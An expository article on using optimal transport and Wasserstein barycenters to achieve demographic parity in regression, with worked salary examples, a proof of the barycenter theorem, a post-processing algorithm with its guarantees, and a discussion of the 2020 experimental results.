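# Optimal transport and Wasserstein barycenters for fair prediction, and where they are brittle

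## What does it mean to align predictions across groups?

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its mass as little as possible overall. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have taken it up over the past decade or so because predictive models often produce different distributions of predictions for different groups, such as higher salary estimates for men than for women or lower credit scores for a minority. Optimal transport can move these distributions onto a common one while changing individual predictions as little as possible. The common distribution is usually a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions.

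*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a job candidate's market salary from the candidate's skills and group. If the market underpays one group, an accurate model will reproduce the underpayment. The base predictor is the model as trained, before any adjustment for fairness, and a group distribution is the distribution of its predictions within one group. Suppose group A has three candidates with predicted salaries of $40,000, $50,000 and $90,000, and group B has three with predicted salaries of $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000.

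### Why one number is not enough

Both groups average 60, so an auditor who compares means finds no disparity. An employer who interviews everyone above 65 also finds none, since one in three candidates in each group scores that high. But with a cutoff of 55, the employer would interview two candidates from group B and only one from group A. With a cutoff of 80, only group A would have a candidate to interview.

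Audits often rely on a few such numbers. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, point to pay-transparency rules in the EU and the UK, which call for medians and quartiles, and to lending audits, which compare approval rates at the lender's threshold. This works when everyone knows which threshold matters, but often nobody does. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, observe that practitioners tend to resist tools that give yes-or-no decisions and prefer scores they can weigh themselves, so each user may apply a different threshold. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, add that equal approval rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at another. Engineers sometimes settle for equal average scores because these are easier to optimize, but equal averages do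 not guarantee equal rates at any given threshold.

Demographic parity is the stricter requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. In symbols, if $f$ is the prediction,

$$P(f \ge z \mid \text{group } a) = P(f \ge z) \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and every value } z.$$

When the distributions of predictions are equal across groups, any cutoff passes the same share of each group. The names for this property vary. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, use "demographic parity" for equal averages and "strong demographic parity" for equal distributions. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) also distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Here, "demographic parity" means the strong form, which is the relevant one for predicted salaries.

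Not everyone should want demographic parity. It ignores the true outcomes, so a predictor can satisfy it and still be wrong about everybody. It appeals most to people who think the differences between groups come from bias in the data or in the world that produced the data. In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) borrow the labels "we're all equal" and "what you see is what you get" for this view and its opposite, and treat the choice between them as a normative one that no algorithm can settle.

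### The vocabulary of transport, on six salaries

A group's cumulative distribution function $F$ gives the share of the group whose predictions are at most a given value. At a prediction of 55, $F$ is 2/3 for group A and 1/3 for group B. A person's rank is the share of their own group whose predictions are at most theirs, so the three candidates in each group have ranks 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Conversely, the quantile function $Q$ takes a rank and returns the prediction at that rank. At rank 2/3, it returns 50 for group A and 60 for group B.

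| Rank | Group A | Group B | Difference | Squared difference | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 45 |
| 2/3 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 400 | 80 |

Turning group A's distribution into group B's requires deciding which salary in A moves to which salary in B. A coupling is a way of pairing the mass of two distributions, and each candidate here carries a third of their group's mass. The rows of the table form one coupling, which pairs salaries by rank. Another pairs 40 with 60, 50 with 50, and 90 with 70. Comparing them requires a ground cost, which assigns a number to moving a prediction from one value to another. If the ground cost is the squared difference, the average is (100 + 100 + 400)/3 = 200 for pairing by rank and (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267, for the alternative. If it is the absolute difference, the average is 40/3 for both.

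Pairing by rank minimizes the total squared difference. If one group has two salaries $x_1 < x_2$ and the other has $y_1 < y_2$, pairing $x_1$ with $y_2$ and $x_2$ with $y_1$ gives a total exactly $2(x_2 - x_1)(y_2 - y_1)$ larger than pairing them in order. Uncrossing any crossed pair therefore lowers the total, and the coupling with no crossed pairs is the one that matches ranks.

A transport map is a more restrictive kind of coupling that sends each value of one distribution to a single value, so that the results follow the other distribution. Matching ranks gives such a map here: 40 goes to 50, 50 to 60 and 90 to 70. If group B had only two candidates, at 50 and 70, each would carry half of the group's mass. Group A's thirds could fill those halves only if the middle candidate's mass were split, with a sixth going to each value. A transport map, unlike a general coupling, cannot split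 mass this way. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) note that such splitting is usually needed with real data, since two groups in a sample rarely have the same size.

The Wasserstein distance is the amount of movement in the cheapest coupling. It comes in several versions. W1 is the smallest possible average movement, here 40/3 or about 13.3. W2 is the smallest root-mean-square movement, here √200 or about 14.1, and W-infinity is the smallest possible value of the largest single movement, here 20. For predictions on a line, matching ranks turns W2 into a formula that needs no search over couplings:

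$$W_2^2(A,B) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_A(u) - Q_B(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

The Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances to the group distributions. With equal weights, its values are the midpoints in the table, 45, 55 and 80. Each group is at a squared distance of 50 from it, so the weighted sum is also 50. Moving group A onto group B would give a weighted sum of 100. In practice, the weights are usually the groups' shares of the population, so the larger group moves less. Chzhen and colleagues proved that, under squared error, the predictions of the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity have this distribution.

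Alignment can also separate individuals who had the same prediction. In the six-salary example, both groups contain a candidate with a predicted salary of 50. The one in group A ranks second of three and moves up to 55, while the one in group B ranks last and moves down to 45. Their predictions now differ by ten thousand dollars only because they belong to different groups. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They argue that when the groups start with different distributions, the only way to equalize the distributions and keep everyone's order across groups is typically to give everyone the same score.

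### Distance moved and the KS gap

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap, a simpler measure of disparity that was already in use, is the largest difference between two groups' cumulative distribution functions. It is 1/3 for the two groups of candidates. Agarwal and colleagues use a version that compares each group with the whole population to limit how far a predictor may depart from parity.

The KS gap depends on how the two groups' predictions interleave, not on how far apart they lie. Suppose group A's predicted salaries are 40, 50 and 60. If group B's are 70, 80 and 90, the groups do not overlap and the KS gap is 1. If group B's are 140, 150 and 160, the KS gap is still 1. W1, which is 30 in the first case and 100 in the second, is surely closer to what the candidates care about. Jiang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because it remains defined and computable when two distributions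 have no values in common, as is typical of finite samples of scores.

An example from del Barrio and colleagues shows how much progress an overlap measure can miss. One group is spread evenly between 10 and 11 and the other between −11 and −10, and both slide toward their barycenter. The total variation distance, which is the share of mass that the two distributions do not have in common, stays at 1 until the groups have covered 20/21 of the way, about 95%, and so does the KS gap. Over the same stretch, the Wasserstein distance falls steadily from 21 to 1. Del Barrio and colleagues, however, conclude that a partial repair of this kind hides nothing, because anyone who saw a score could still name the person's group with certainty. Both readings are right, because the Wasserstein distance better measures how unequal the scores are, while overlap better measures whether a score reveals the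 group.

The two kinds of measure are related. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) restates W1 as the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, and the KS gap is the largest vertical distance between them. For scores between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues interpret this area as the expected difference in approval rates when the cutoff is chosen at random. Yes/no predictions can only move between no and yes, and *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) shows that a Wasserstein measure of unfairness then reduces to the ordinary gap in rates.

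W1, the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions (CDFs), can be small even when the KS gap, the largest vertical distance between them, is large. If everyone in group A has a prediction of 50.00 and everyone in group B has 50.01, W1 is 0.01 but the KS gap is 1, and a cutoff between the two values rejects everyone in one group. A bound on the density of either distribution limits how large the KS gap can be for a given W1. Suppose the KS gap is $K$ and one distribution has a density of at most $C$. On one side of the point where the gap is largest, the distance between the CDFs shrinks no faster than slope $C$, so the area between them contains a triangle of area $K^2/(2C)$, and therefore $K \le \sqrt{2C\,W_1}$. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove a similar bound for W2. They still prefer W2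 as the measure of unfairness under squared error because it lets them calculate exactly how much accuracy is lost at each level of fairness, and they have no such result for the KS gap.

As a running example, take two groups with smooth distributions of predictions. Group A is 80% of the population, and its predictions are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Group B is the other 20%, and its predictions are normally distributed with mean 40 and standard deviation 5. The KS gap is about 0.54, while the triangle argument alone gives an upper bound of 0.90. W1 is about 10.1. W2 is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, where 10 is the difference in means and 5 is the difference in standard deviations.

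### From repaired data to fair regression

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues introduced the idea of matching ranks across groups to this literature in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), which repaired the input data without changing the model. In their invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, and after the repair both have 625. The repair moves each group to a "median" distribution, which minimizes the sum of W1 distances to the groups. Zehlike and colleagues applied the method to scores and used the W2 barycenter instead, because they held that a score loses usefulness at an increasing rate as it gets further from the truth. Gordaliza, del Barrio and colleagues (2019) bounded the accuracy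 that a classifier can lose on repaired data and showed that the W2 barycenter minimizes the bound. For classifiers' output scores, Jiang and colleagues proved that the W1 barycenter changes the fewest decisions on average over random cutoffs, and Chiappa and colleagues extended the approach to regression, using W2 instead of W1. Two teams independently connected the best fair regression to a barycenter problem in 2020: Chzhen and colleagues, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (May 2026) still builds its predictor on the W2 barycenter.

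### Four charges

Two months earlier, Charpentier and colleagues had called transport methods elegant and granted that they can provide strong guarantees, but warned that they "may be brittle in practice" for four reasons. The methods "depend on a choice of ground cost", as the two couplings of the six salaries show by tying under one cost but not under another. They also "can be sensitive to outliers/heavy tails". For example, changing group A's 90 to 900 raises W1 from 13 to 283, while the KS gap stays at 1/3. Finally, they "may behave poorly under multimodality or group imbalance", meaning when predictions form separate clusters or when one group is much smaller than the other.

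Charpentier and colleagues give no derivation where they make these criticisms, and their synthetic experiment cannot test the fourth because its two groups are of equal size. They use the list to motivate localized parity, which requires demographic parity only at chosen thresholds, quantiles or ranges. The criticisms still deserve consideration because they come from people who developed the method. Denis and Hebiri, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that proved the barycenter theorem for regression, and Charpentier and Hu have published barycenter methods of their own. Zehlike and colleagues had already warned that their own algorithm does not work well when a group is small or its scores vary little.

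## Why is the most accurate fair predictor a Wasserstein barycenter?

The case for transport methods rests on the barycenter theorem, which Chzhen et al. and Le Gouic et al. proved in 2020. The proof takes only a few steps.

### Squared error is noise plus movement

Let $Y$ be the outcome, such as a salary, $X$ a person's features and $S$ their group. With no fairness requirement, the predictor with the smallest expected squared error is the regression function $f^*(X,S)$, which is the average outcome among people with the same features and group. Suppose for now that the base predictor is exactly this function. Any other predictor $g$ then satisfies

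$$E(Y-g)^2 = E(Y-f^*)^2 + E(f^*-g)^2.$$

Expanding the square on the left also produces a cross term, $2E[(Y-f^*)(f^*-g)]$, which is zero because $f^*-g$ is constant and $Y-f^*$ averages zero among people with the same features and group.

The term $E(Y-f^*)^2$ is noise that is the same for every $g$, so it doesn't affect which predictor is best. The remaining term is the average squared distance by which $g$ moves the base predictions. The most accurate fair predictor is therefore the one that satisfies demographic parity and moves the base predictions least. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that they need squared error only for this step. Other losses generally lead to a different common distribution, as *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows.

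### The cheapest way to a common distribution

Let $\nu$ be the distribution that a fair predictor $g$ has in every group, and hold it fixed for the moment. Each member of group $s$ has a base prediction and a new prediction. Across the group, the base predictions follow the group distribution $\mu_s$ and the new ones follow $\nu$, so the pairs form a coupling of $\mu_s$ and $\nu$. By definition, no coupling has a smaller average squared movement than $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$. If $p_s$ is the group's share of the population, every fair predictor with common distribution $\nu$ therefore satisfies

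$$E(f^*-g)^2 \ge \sum_s p_s\, W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

Matching ranks attains this bound. Let $F_s$ be the cumulative distribution function of group $s$ and $Q_\nu$ the quantile function of $\nu$. The transport map $T_s(z) = Q_\nu(F_s(z))$ sends each prediction to the value at the same rank in $\nu$. If $\mu_s$ has a density, the ranks $F_s(z)$ within the group are uniform on $[0,1]$, so the new predictions follow $\nu$. Matching ranks minimizes the average squared movement over all couplings of $\mu_s$ and $\nu$, so the average for group $s$ is $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$.

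It remains to choose $\nu$. The best choice minimizes the weighted sum of squared W2 distances to the group distributions, which is the definition of their Wasserstein barycenter. Hence

$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}} E(f^*-g)^2 = \min_\nu \sum_s p_s\, W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

Agueh and Carlier introduced this barycenter in 2011 in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space* and showed that it exists and is unique. Each group's weight is its share of the population because expected error is an average over the population.

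Le Gouic and colleagues prove most of the argument for any requirement that concerns only the group distributions, not just demographic parity. One example is a cap on how much the groups' average predictions may vary. Under any such requirement, the extra error is the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to any set of distributions that meets it.

### The formula

Since predictions are single numbers, each squared W2 distance is an integral over ranks. If $Q$ is the quantile function of the common distribution, the weighted sum is

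$$\int_0^1 \sum_s p_s \big(Q_s(u)-Q(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

Feng and colleagues minimize this one rank at a time. At rank $u$, the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to the groups' quantiles is their weighted average. These averages never decrease as $u$ rises, so together they form a valid quantile function. The best fair predictor is therefore

$$g^*(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

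The fair prediction for a person depends on their rank within their own group. It is the average of the predictions at that rank in every group, weighted by each group's share of the population. People with the same rank therefore receive the same prediction, whichever group they belong to.

Ranks are spread evenly in every group, so a person's rank carries no information about their group. Among people at rank $u$, a share $p_s$ therefore belongs to group $s$, and their outcomes average $Q_s(u)$. This makes the fair prediction the average outcome of everyone at rank $u$, which is the best prediction possible from rank alone.

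### The running example

In the running example, a person who is $z$ standard deviations above their group's mean has a base prediction of $50+10z$ in group A, which is 80% of the population, or $40+5z$ in group B. For normal distributions, equal $z$ means equal rank, so the fair prediction is

$$0.8(50+10z) + 0.2(40+5z) = 48+9z.$$

The barycenter is therefore $N(48, 9^2)$.

| Standard deviations from group mean | Base prediction in A | Base prediction in B | Fair prediction |
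|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| −2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| −1 | 40 | 35 | 39 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 57 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 66 |

A member of group B who scores 45 and a member of group A who scores 60 both receive 57 after alignment. With a cutoff of 60, 16% of group A and almost nobody in group B pass under the base predictor. After alignment, 9% of each group passes.

Although group B has the lower average prediction, alignment lowers the predictions of some of its members. For a member of B three standard deviations below the group's mean, the prediction falls from 25 to 21. This happens because group A's predictions are more spread out, so its lowest predictions are below B's lowest. The two quantile functions cross at 30, and the 2.3% of group B below that point receive lower predictions after alignment. If a lender rejected everyone below 25, B's rejection rate would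 rise from about 0.1% to 0.5%. Demographic parity equalizes the distributions at the bottom as well as at the top, and the theorem does not guarantee that a disadvantaged group gains at every rank.

### The price of parity

Requiring parity raises the lowest achievable expected squared error by the smallest value of $E(f^*-g)^2$ over fair predictors $g$. The best fair predictor shifts predictions for group A by $-2-z$ points, for an average squared shift of $2^2+1^2=5$. It shifts predictions for group B by $8+4z$ points, for an average squared shift of $8^2+4^2=80$. The expected squared error therefore rises by $0.8\times5+0.2\times80=20$.

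With two groups, there is a shortcut. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, split the loss into one part that depends on the weighted average of the two new quantile functions and another that depends on the gap between them. Keeping the weighted average as it was makes the first part zero. Parity closes the gap completely, which costs

$$p(1-p)\,W_2^2(A,B),$$

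where $p$ is one group's share. Here $W_2^2(A,B)$ is 125, so the price is $0.8\times0.2\times125=20$.

The difference in means contributes 100 of the 125, and the difference in standard deviations contributes the other 25. Equalizing only the averages would therefore add at least $0.16\times100=16$ to the mean squared error. Lowering everyone in A by 2 points and raising everyone in B by 8 achieves this minimum. With a cutoff of 60, about 11.5% of A would then pass but only 0.8% of B. Demographic parity adds 4 more to the error and equalizes the pass rates at every cutoff.

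Any other common distribution requires a larger mean squared change in predictions than the barycenter does. If predictions keep their within-group order, the excess is exactly the squared W2 distance between the chosen distribution and the barycenter. Raising group B to A's distribution, with group A untouched, gives a mean squared change of $20+5=25$. Moving group A to B's distribution gives $20+80=100$, and giving everyone the same prediction of 48 gives $20+81=101$.

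The most accurate fair predictor also preserves the ranking within each group. An employer could align group A properly but draw group B's predictions at random from $N(48, 9^2)$. This satisfies demographic parity, which constrains only the distributions, but it raises B's average squared movement from 80 to $8^2+5^2+9^2=170$ and the total transport cost from 20 to 38. Rank matching rules out such careless treatment of one group, but the requirement to match ranks comes from minimizing error rather than from parity.

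How much an increase of 20 squared points in expected squared error matters depends on how accurate the base predictor was. If its expected squared error was 100, parity raises this to 120, and the root-mean-square error goes from 10 to about 11. Chzhen and Schreuder measure the base predictor's unfairness by the same quantity, the weighted sum of squared distances to the barycenter, so removing all the unfairness increases the expected squared error by the amount of unfairness removed.

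### What the theorem assumes

Both proofs from 2020 assume that each group distribution has a density. Chzhen and Schreuder assume only finite variances and no atoms (single values that a positive share of the group receives). *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the same no-atoms condition for transport maps on a line in general.

Atoms are a problem because a transport map cannot split them. Suppose the base predictor gave everyone in group B a prediction of 40, while group A stayed at $N(50, 10^2)$. The barycenter would be $N(48, 8^2)$, and no rule that depends only on group and base prediction could spread the single value 40 over that distribution. Le Gouic and colleagues solve this by giving each member of B a random rank and then the barycenter's value at that rank. The result is still optimal, but two people with identical features can receive different predictions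 by chance. Ties are common because models such as decision trees give everyone in the same leaf the same prediction.

The predictor must also know each person's group, because it needs the person's rank in that group. Laws and company policies often forbid predictors from using the group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) studies how to find the best fair predictor without access to the group, a case where the formula above does not apply.

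The assumption that the base predictor equals the regression function is never quite true, but an approximate version of the theorem survives. Suppose the base predictor $f$ differs from $f^*$ by a root-mean-square distance of $\delta$, and let $\hat g$ be the fair predictor closest to $f$. Since $g^*$ is also fair, $\hat g$ is at least as close to $f$ as $g^*$ is. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for root-mean-square distance and using the triangle inequality twice,

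$$\|\hat g-f^*\| \le \|\hat g-f\|+\delta \le \|g^*-f\|+\delta \le \|g^*-f^*\|+2\delta.$$

In the running example, the best fair predictor is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points, from the regression function. If the base predictor is off by 1 point, aligning it gives a fair predictor at most 6.5 points from the regression function. A poor base predictor reduces accuracy, but its aligned predictions still satisfy parity because ranks spread evenly whether or not the predictions are accurate.

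The formula also applies only to single-number predictions. The coupling argument extends to vector-valued predictions, but vectors have no natural ranks to match. For yes/no outcomes such as loan repayment, $f^*$ is a probability, and the theorem applies to the predicted probability rather than to the lender's decision.

### What alignment preserves and what it changes

Alignment preserves the order within each group. If one member of B has a higher base prediction than another, their fair prediction is at least as high as the other's, because neither the rank nor the weighted average of quantiles decreases as the base prediction rises. Chzhen and Schreuder also prove that the overall mean stays the same, so if the predictions are salaries, the total payroll does not change. In the running example, the mean is $0.8\times50+0.2\times40=48$ both before and after alignment.

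Alignment leaves total pay at a given rank unchanged. Group A has four members for every member of B, and four salaries of 60 plus one of 45 add up to 285, as do five salaries of 57. A calculation by Chzhen and colleagues may seem to conflict with this because it compares just one candidate from each group at the same rank, and their combined pay rises from 105 to 114.

The adjustment can reverse the order of candidates from different groups. A candidate from A at 55, half a standard deviation above the group mean, moves to 52.5, while a candidate from B at 45 moves to 57. The first candidate started 10 points ahead and ends 4.5 points behind, although their expected outcome is higher according to the base predictor.

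Accuracy within each group falls too. Among the people who receive a prediction of 57, outcomes average $0.8\times60+0.2\times45=57$, so the prediction is right on average. But it is 3 points too low for members of A and 12 points too high for members of B. The error is larger for B because B is a smaller share of the population. For salaries, raising B's predictions above the current market rate may be the goal. For credit scores, the same adjustment would mean lending to members of B based on scores that overstate how likely they are to repay.

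### A lower bound on the groups' errors

In *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, Han Zhao proves a limit on how accurate a fair predictor can be in both groups at once. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the root-mean-square errors in the two groups, and let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the distributions of the true outcomes. Every predictor that satisfies demographic parity has

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B \ge W_2(Y_A,Y_B).$$

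The proof uses the triangle inequality. Within each group, predictions and outcomes form a coupling, so the group's error is at least the W2 distance between its outcomes and the common distribution of predictions. The distances from A's outcomes and B's outcomes to that common distribution add up to at least the distance between A's outcomes and B's outcomes. The proof doesn't require the outcome distributions to have densities, and the bound holds whether or not the predictor uses group membership.

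Zhao proves the same result for average absolute error and W1. It follows that the two groups' average absolute errors must add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes. If that difference is 10 points, at least one group has an average error of 5 points or more, however good the model and the data are.

When outcomes have no noise, the barycenter predictor meets the root-mean-square bound exactly. In the running example, the errors would be $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ in group A and $\sqrt{80}\approx8.9$ in group B, which add up to 11.2, the W2 distance between the groups. Moving group B all the way to A's distribution also meets the bound, with errors of 0 in A and 11.2 in B. The bound therefore limits the sum of the errors but not how it is split between the groups. Minimizing expected squared error over the population selects the barycenter.

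Zhao also shows that the error in the whole population must be at least the smaller group's share times the distance between the groups. Here that is $0.2\times11.2\approx2.2$ points, about half of the best fair predictor's actual error of 4.5 points. For squared error, the barycenter theorem is more informative because it gives the exact minimum. It is also more useful when the data are noisy, because Zhao's bound on the extra error subtracts twice the sum of the groups' unavoidable errors. If noise had a standard deviation of 5 points in each group, Zhao's bound would be $11.2-20$, which is negative and therefore uninformative, while the extra squared error from requiring parity would still be 20.

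Zhao also argues, informally and for noiseless outcomes, that parity reduces a predictor's accuracy more if the predictor can use the group. Zhao's reason is that access to the group improves accuracy when parity is not required, but predictors with and without access have the same options under parity. This is right when the group determines the outcome and the features are uninformative. A predictor with access is then perfect unless parity is required, while parity does not reduce the accuracy of a predictor without access.

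But under parity, a predictor that uses the group can be more accurate than one that doesn't. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a feature is 1 for half of one group and a tenth of the other, and 0 for everyone else. The outcome equals the feature, so without parity both kinds of predictor are perfect. Under parity, a predictor that uses only the feature must give everyone the same value, because any other rule would produce different distributions in the two groups. The best such value is 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.21. A predictor that also uses the group can follow the barycenter, breaking ties at random, which reduces the expected squared error by more than half, to $0.5\times0.5\times0.4=0.10$.

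## How is the fair predictor computed from data, and how did it perform?

The formula for the best fair predictor depends on the regression function, the group distributions and the groups' shares of the population, none of which is known exactly. Chzhen and colleagues estimate them from data and put the estimates into the formula. Their algorithm is a form of post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model.

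### The algorithm

1. Train a base predictor on people with known features, group and outcome.
2. Take a further sample of people with known features and group. Separate them by group and split each group into two halves, a "rank half" and a "quantile half".
3. Compute everyone's base prediction and add jitter, a random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The paper suggests a value of $\sigma$ as small as 0.00001.
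4. Sort the jittered predictions in each half.
5. For a new person, compute the base prediction, add jitter, and find what share of the rank half of their own group lies at or below it.
6. Look up the prediction at that rank in the quantile half of every group, and average these predictions using the groups' shares of the population as weights.

Suppose each half in the running example contains only four people. In group B, the rank half has predictions of 34, 38, 41 and 46, and the quantile half has 35, 39, 42 and 45. Group A's quantile half has 39, 47, 54 and 62. A new member of B has a base prediction of 43. Three of the four people in B's rank half score lower, so this person's rank is 3/4. The value at that rank is 54 in group A and 42 in group B, so the fair prediction is $0.8\times54+0.2\times42=51.6$. With the true distributions it would be 53.4, so the small sample makes the prediction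 about 2 points too low.

The algorithm sorts only once. After that, each new prediction needs one search through a sorted list, which takes about 20 comparisons for a group of a million.

Jitter breaks ties, much like the random ranks of Le Gouic and colleagues. If a third of group B shared one prediction, jitter would spread those members over a third of the group's ranks.

### Why the adjustment needs no outcomes

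Only step 1 uses outcomes. The ranks, quantiles and shares describe how the base predictor scores people, which depends on their features and group but not their outcomes. This helps when outcomes arrive late or never. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, but it can use every application to estimate the group distributions.

Feng and colleagues' 2026 method does use outcomes in the adjustment. It ranks people within their groups in the same way, then pools the groups and fits one non-decreasing curve that predicts outcomes from ranks. Under squared error, this curve estimates the same weighted average of quantiles, because that average is also the mean outcome of everyone at a given rank. The method needs outcome data for the adjustment, but it also handles losses such as absolute error, for which the best common distribution generally has no explicit formula.

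### How close the result comes to parity

The algorithm estimates ranks from a finite sample, so it does not reach parity exactly. Let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the numbers of people from each group in the sample of step 2. Chzhen and colleagues prove that

$$E[\text{KS gap}] \le \frac{6}{\sqrt{\min(N_A,N_B)+1}}.$$

The KS gap here is the gap in the whole population, and the expectation averages over the random samples. The bound holds for any distribution of the data and any base predictor, however inaccurate, but it assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the people who will later receive predictions.

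The bound comes from the error in the estimated ranks. Everyone's fair prediction is the same non-decreasing function of their estimated rank, so a cutoff on fair predictions amounts to a cutoff $t$ on estimated ranks that is the same in both groups. If the ranks were exact, a share $t$ of each group would fall below it. With estimated ranks, the share can differ from $t$ by at most the largest distance between the estimated and the true cumulative distribution function of the group's predictions. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the average of this distance by $\sqrt{\pi/(2m)}$ for a sample of $m$ people. The rank half has $m=N/2$ people, so each group contributes at most $\sqrt{\pi/N}$. Together the two groups contribute at most about $3.5/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is now the size of the smaller group's sample, so the published constant of 6 is somewhat cautious.

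If the smaller group has 10,000 people in the sample, the published bound is 0.06. With 1,000 people it is 0.19, and with 50 it is 0.84, which rules out very little.

Chzhen and colleagues also prove a far smaller bound, $2/(\min(N_A,N_B)+2)$, on the gap between the groups after averaging each group's distribution of fair predictions over all the samples that could have occurred. When both groups have equally large samples, this averaged gap is exactly zero. Before anyone draws the data, a new person is equally likely to land in any of the $m+1$ positions among the $m$ people in the rank half, so members of both groups face the same odds. This argument requires the ranks to be independent of the estimated quantiles, which is why the algorithm splits the sample. But an employer draws only one sample, which by chance will favor one group or the other for as long as the model is in use, so the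 bound of $6/\sqrt{\min(N_A,N_B)+1}$ is the relevant one for the people the model scores.

### How close the result comes to the best fair predictor

Neither of these guarantees says anything about accuracy. A guarantee of accuracy needs stronger assumptions. Chzhen and colleagues assume that the base predictor is typically within some distance $r$ of the regression function, with much larger errors exponentially rare. They also assume that the regression function's values have a density in each group that stays between two positive constants. If the jitter is small enough, the fitted predictor $\hat g$ and the best fair predictor $g^*$ then satisfy

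$$E|\hat g-g^*| \le C\,\max\Big(r,\ \sum_s \frac{p_s}{\sqrt{N_s}},\ \sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $N$ is the number of people used to estimate the groups' shares, and $C$ depends on the assumptions but not on the sample sizes. The sum over groups is the cost of estimating the group distributions, and $\sqrt{K/N}$ is the cost of estimating the shares. Both shrink as the unlabeled sample grows, and then the error $r$ of the base predictor dominates.

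The density assumptions limit how much the formula can amplify errors. An error in the base prediction causes a larger error in rank where the density is high, because many people there have similar predictions. An error in rank causes a larger error in the quantile where the density is low. In the running example, an error of 1 point for a member of group B is a fifth of a standard deviation, so it changes the fair prediction by 1.8 points. The same error for a member of group A changes it by 0.9 points.

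The assumption that the density has a positive lower bound excludes even the normal distributions of the running example, because their densities approach zero in the tails. Chzhen and colleagues call this assumption rather strong and believe that a milder condition on the moments could replace it, but the upper bound seems to be necessary.

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) presents a post-processing algorithm that is minimax optimal in various settings, which means no other method can guarantee a lower worst-case error in those settings. It concludes that practitioners can focus on ordinary regression and adjust the result for fairness afterwards.

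### The 2020 experiments

Chzhen and colleagues tested their algorithm on five datasets. They randomly split each one into 70% training and 30% test data, repeated this 30 times, and averaged the squared error and the KS gap on the test data. The table gives the results before and after alignment for regularized linear least squares and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

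| Dataset and outcome | Groups | KS gap, linear | Squared error, linear | KS gap, forest | Squared error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIME: violent crime in 1,994 US communities | Race | .55 → .12 | .033 → .041 | .45 → .08 | .020 → .033 |
| LAW: grades of 20,649 US law students | Race | .15 → .02 | .107 → .141 | .11 → .02 | .046 → .064 |
| NLSY: grades in a US survey of young people | Race | .73 → .09 | .153 → .203 | .55 → .03 | .055 → .070 |
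| STUD: grades of 649 Portuguese school students | Gender | .50 → .04 | 4.77 → 5.62 | .45 → .02 | 3.59 → 4.18 |
| UNIV: grades of 5,000 university students | Gender | .14 → .02 | 2.24 → 2.98 | .10 → .01 | 1.31 → 1.49 |

Alignment reduced the KS gap by 78% to 96% and raised the squared error by 14% to 65%. The error rose most on CRIME with random forests. That dataset divides communities, rather than people, into two groups by the share of their residents who are Black. The average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .35 in one group and .13 in the other.

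Rival methods were generally more accurate but left more disparity. On NLSY with linear models, one of them had a squared error of only .156 but a KS gap of .50. With random forests, the barycenter method had on average about 12% more error and a KS gap about 53% smaller than the method of Agarwal and colleagues. Chzhen and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method's error rises by a smaller percentage than the gap falls, but this test is lenient because the two percentages measure different things and a gap can fall by at most 100%.

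Even under exact parity, the measured KS gap would not be zero, because two random samples from the same distribution differ by chance. On the CRIME test set, which has about 600 communities in two groups of similar size, it would average about .07. The .08 that remained with random forests is therefore nearly as low as could be expected on a test set of this size.

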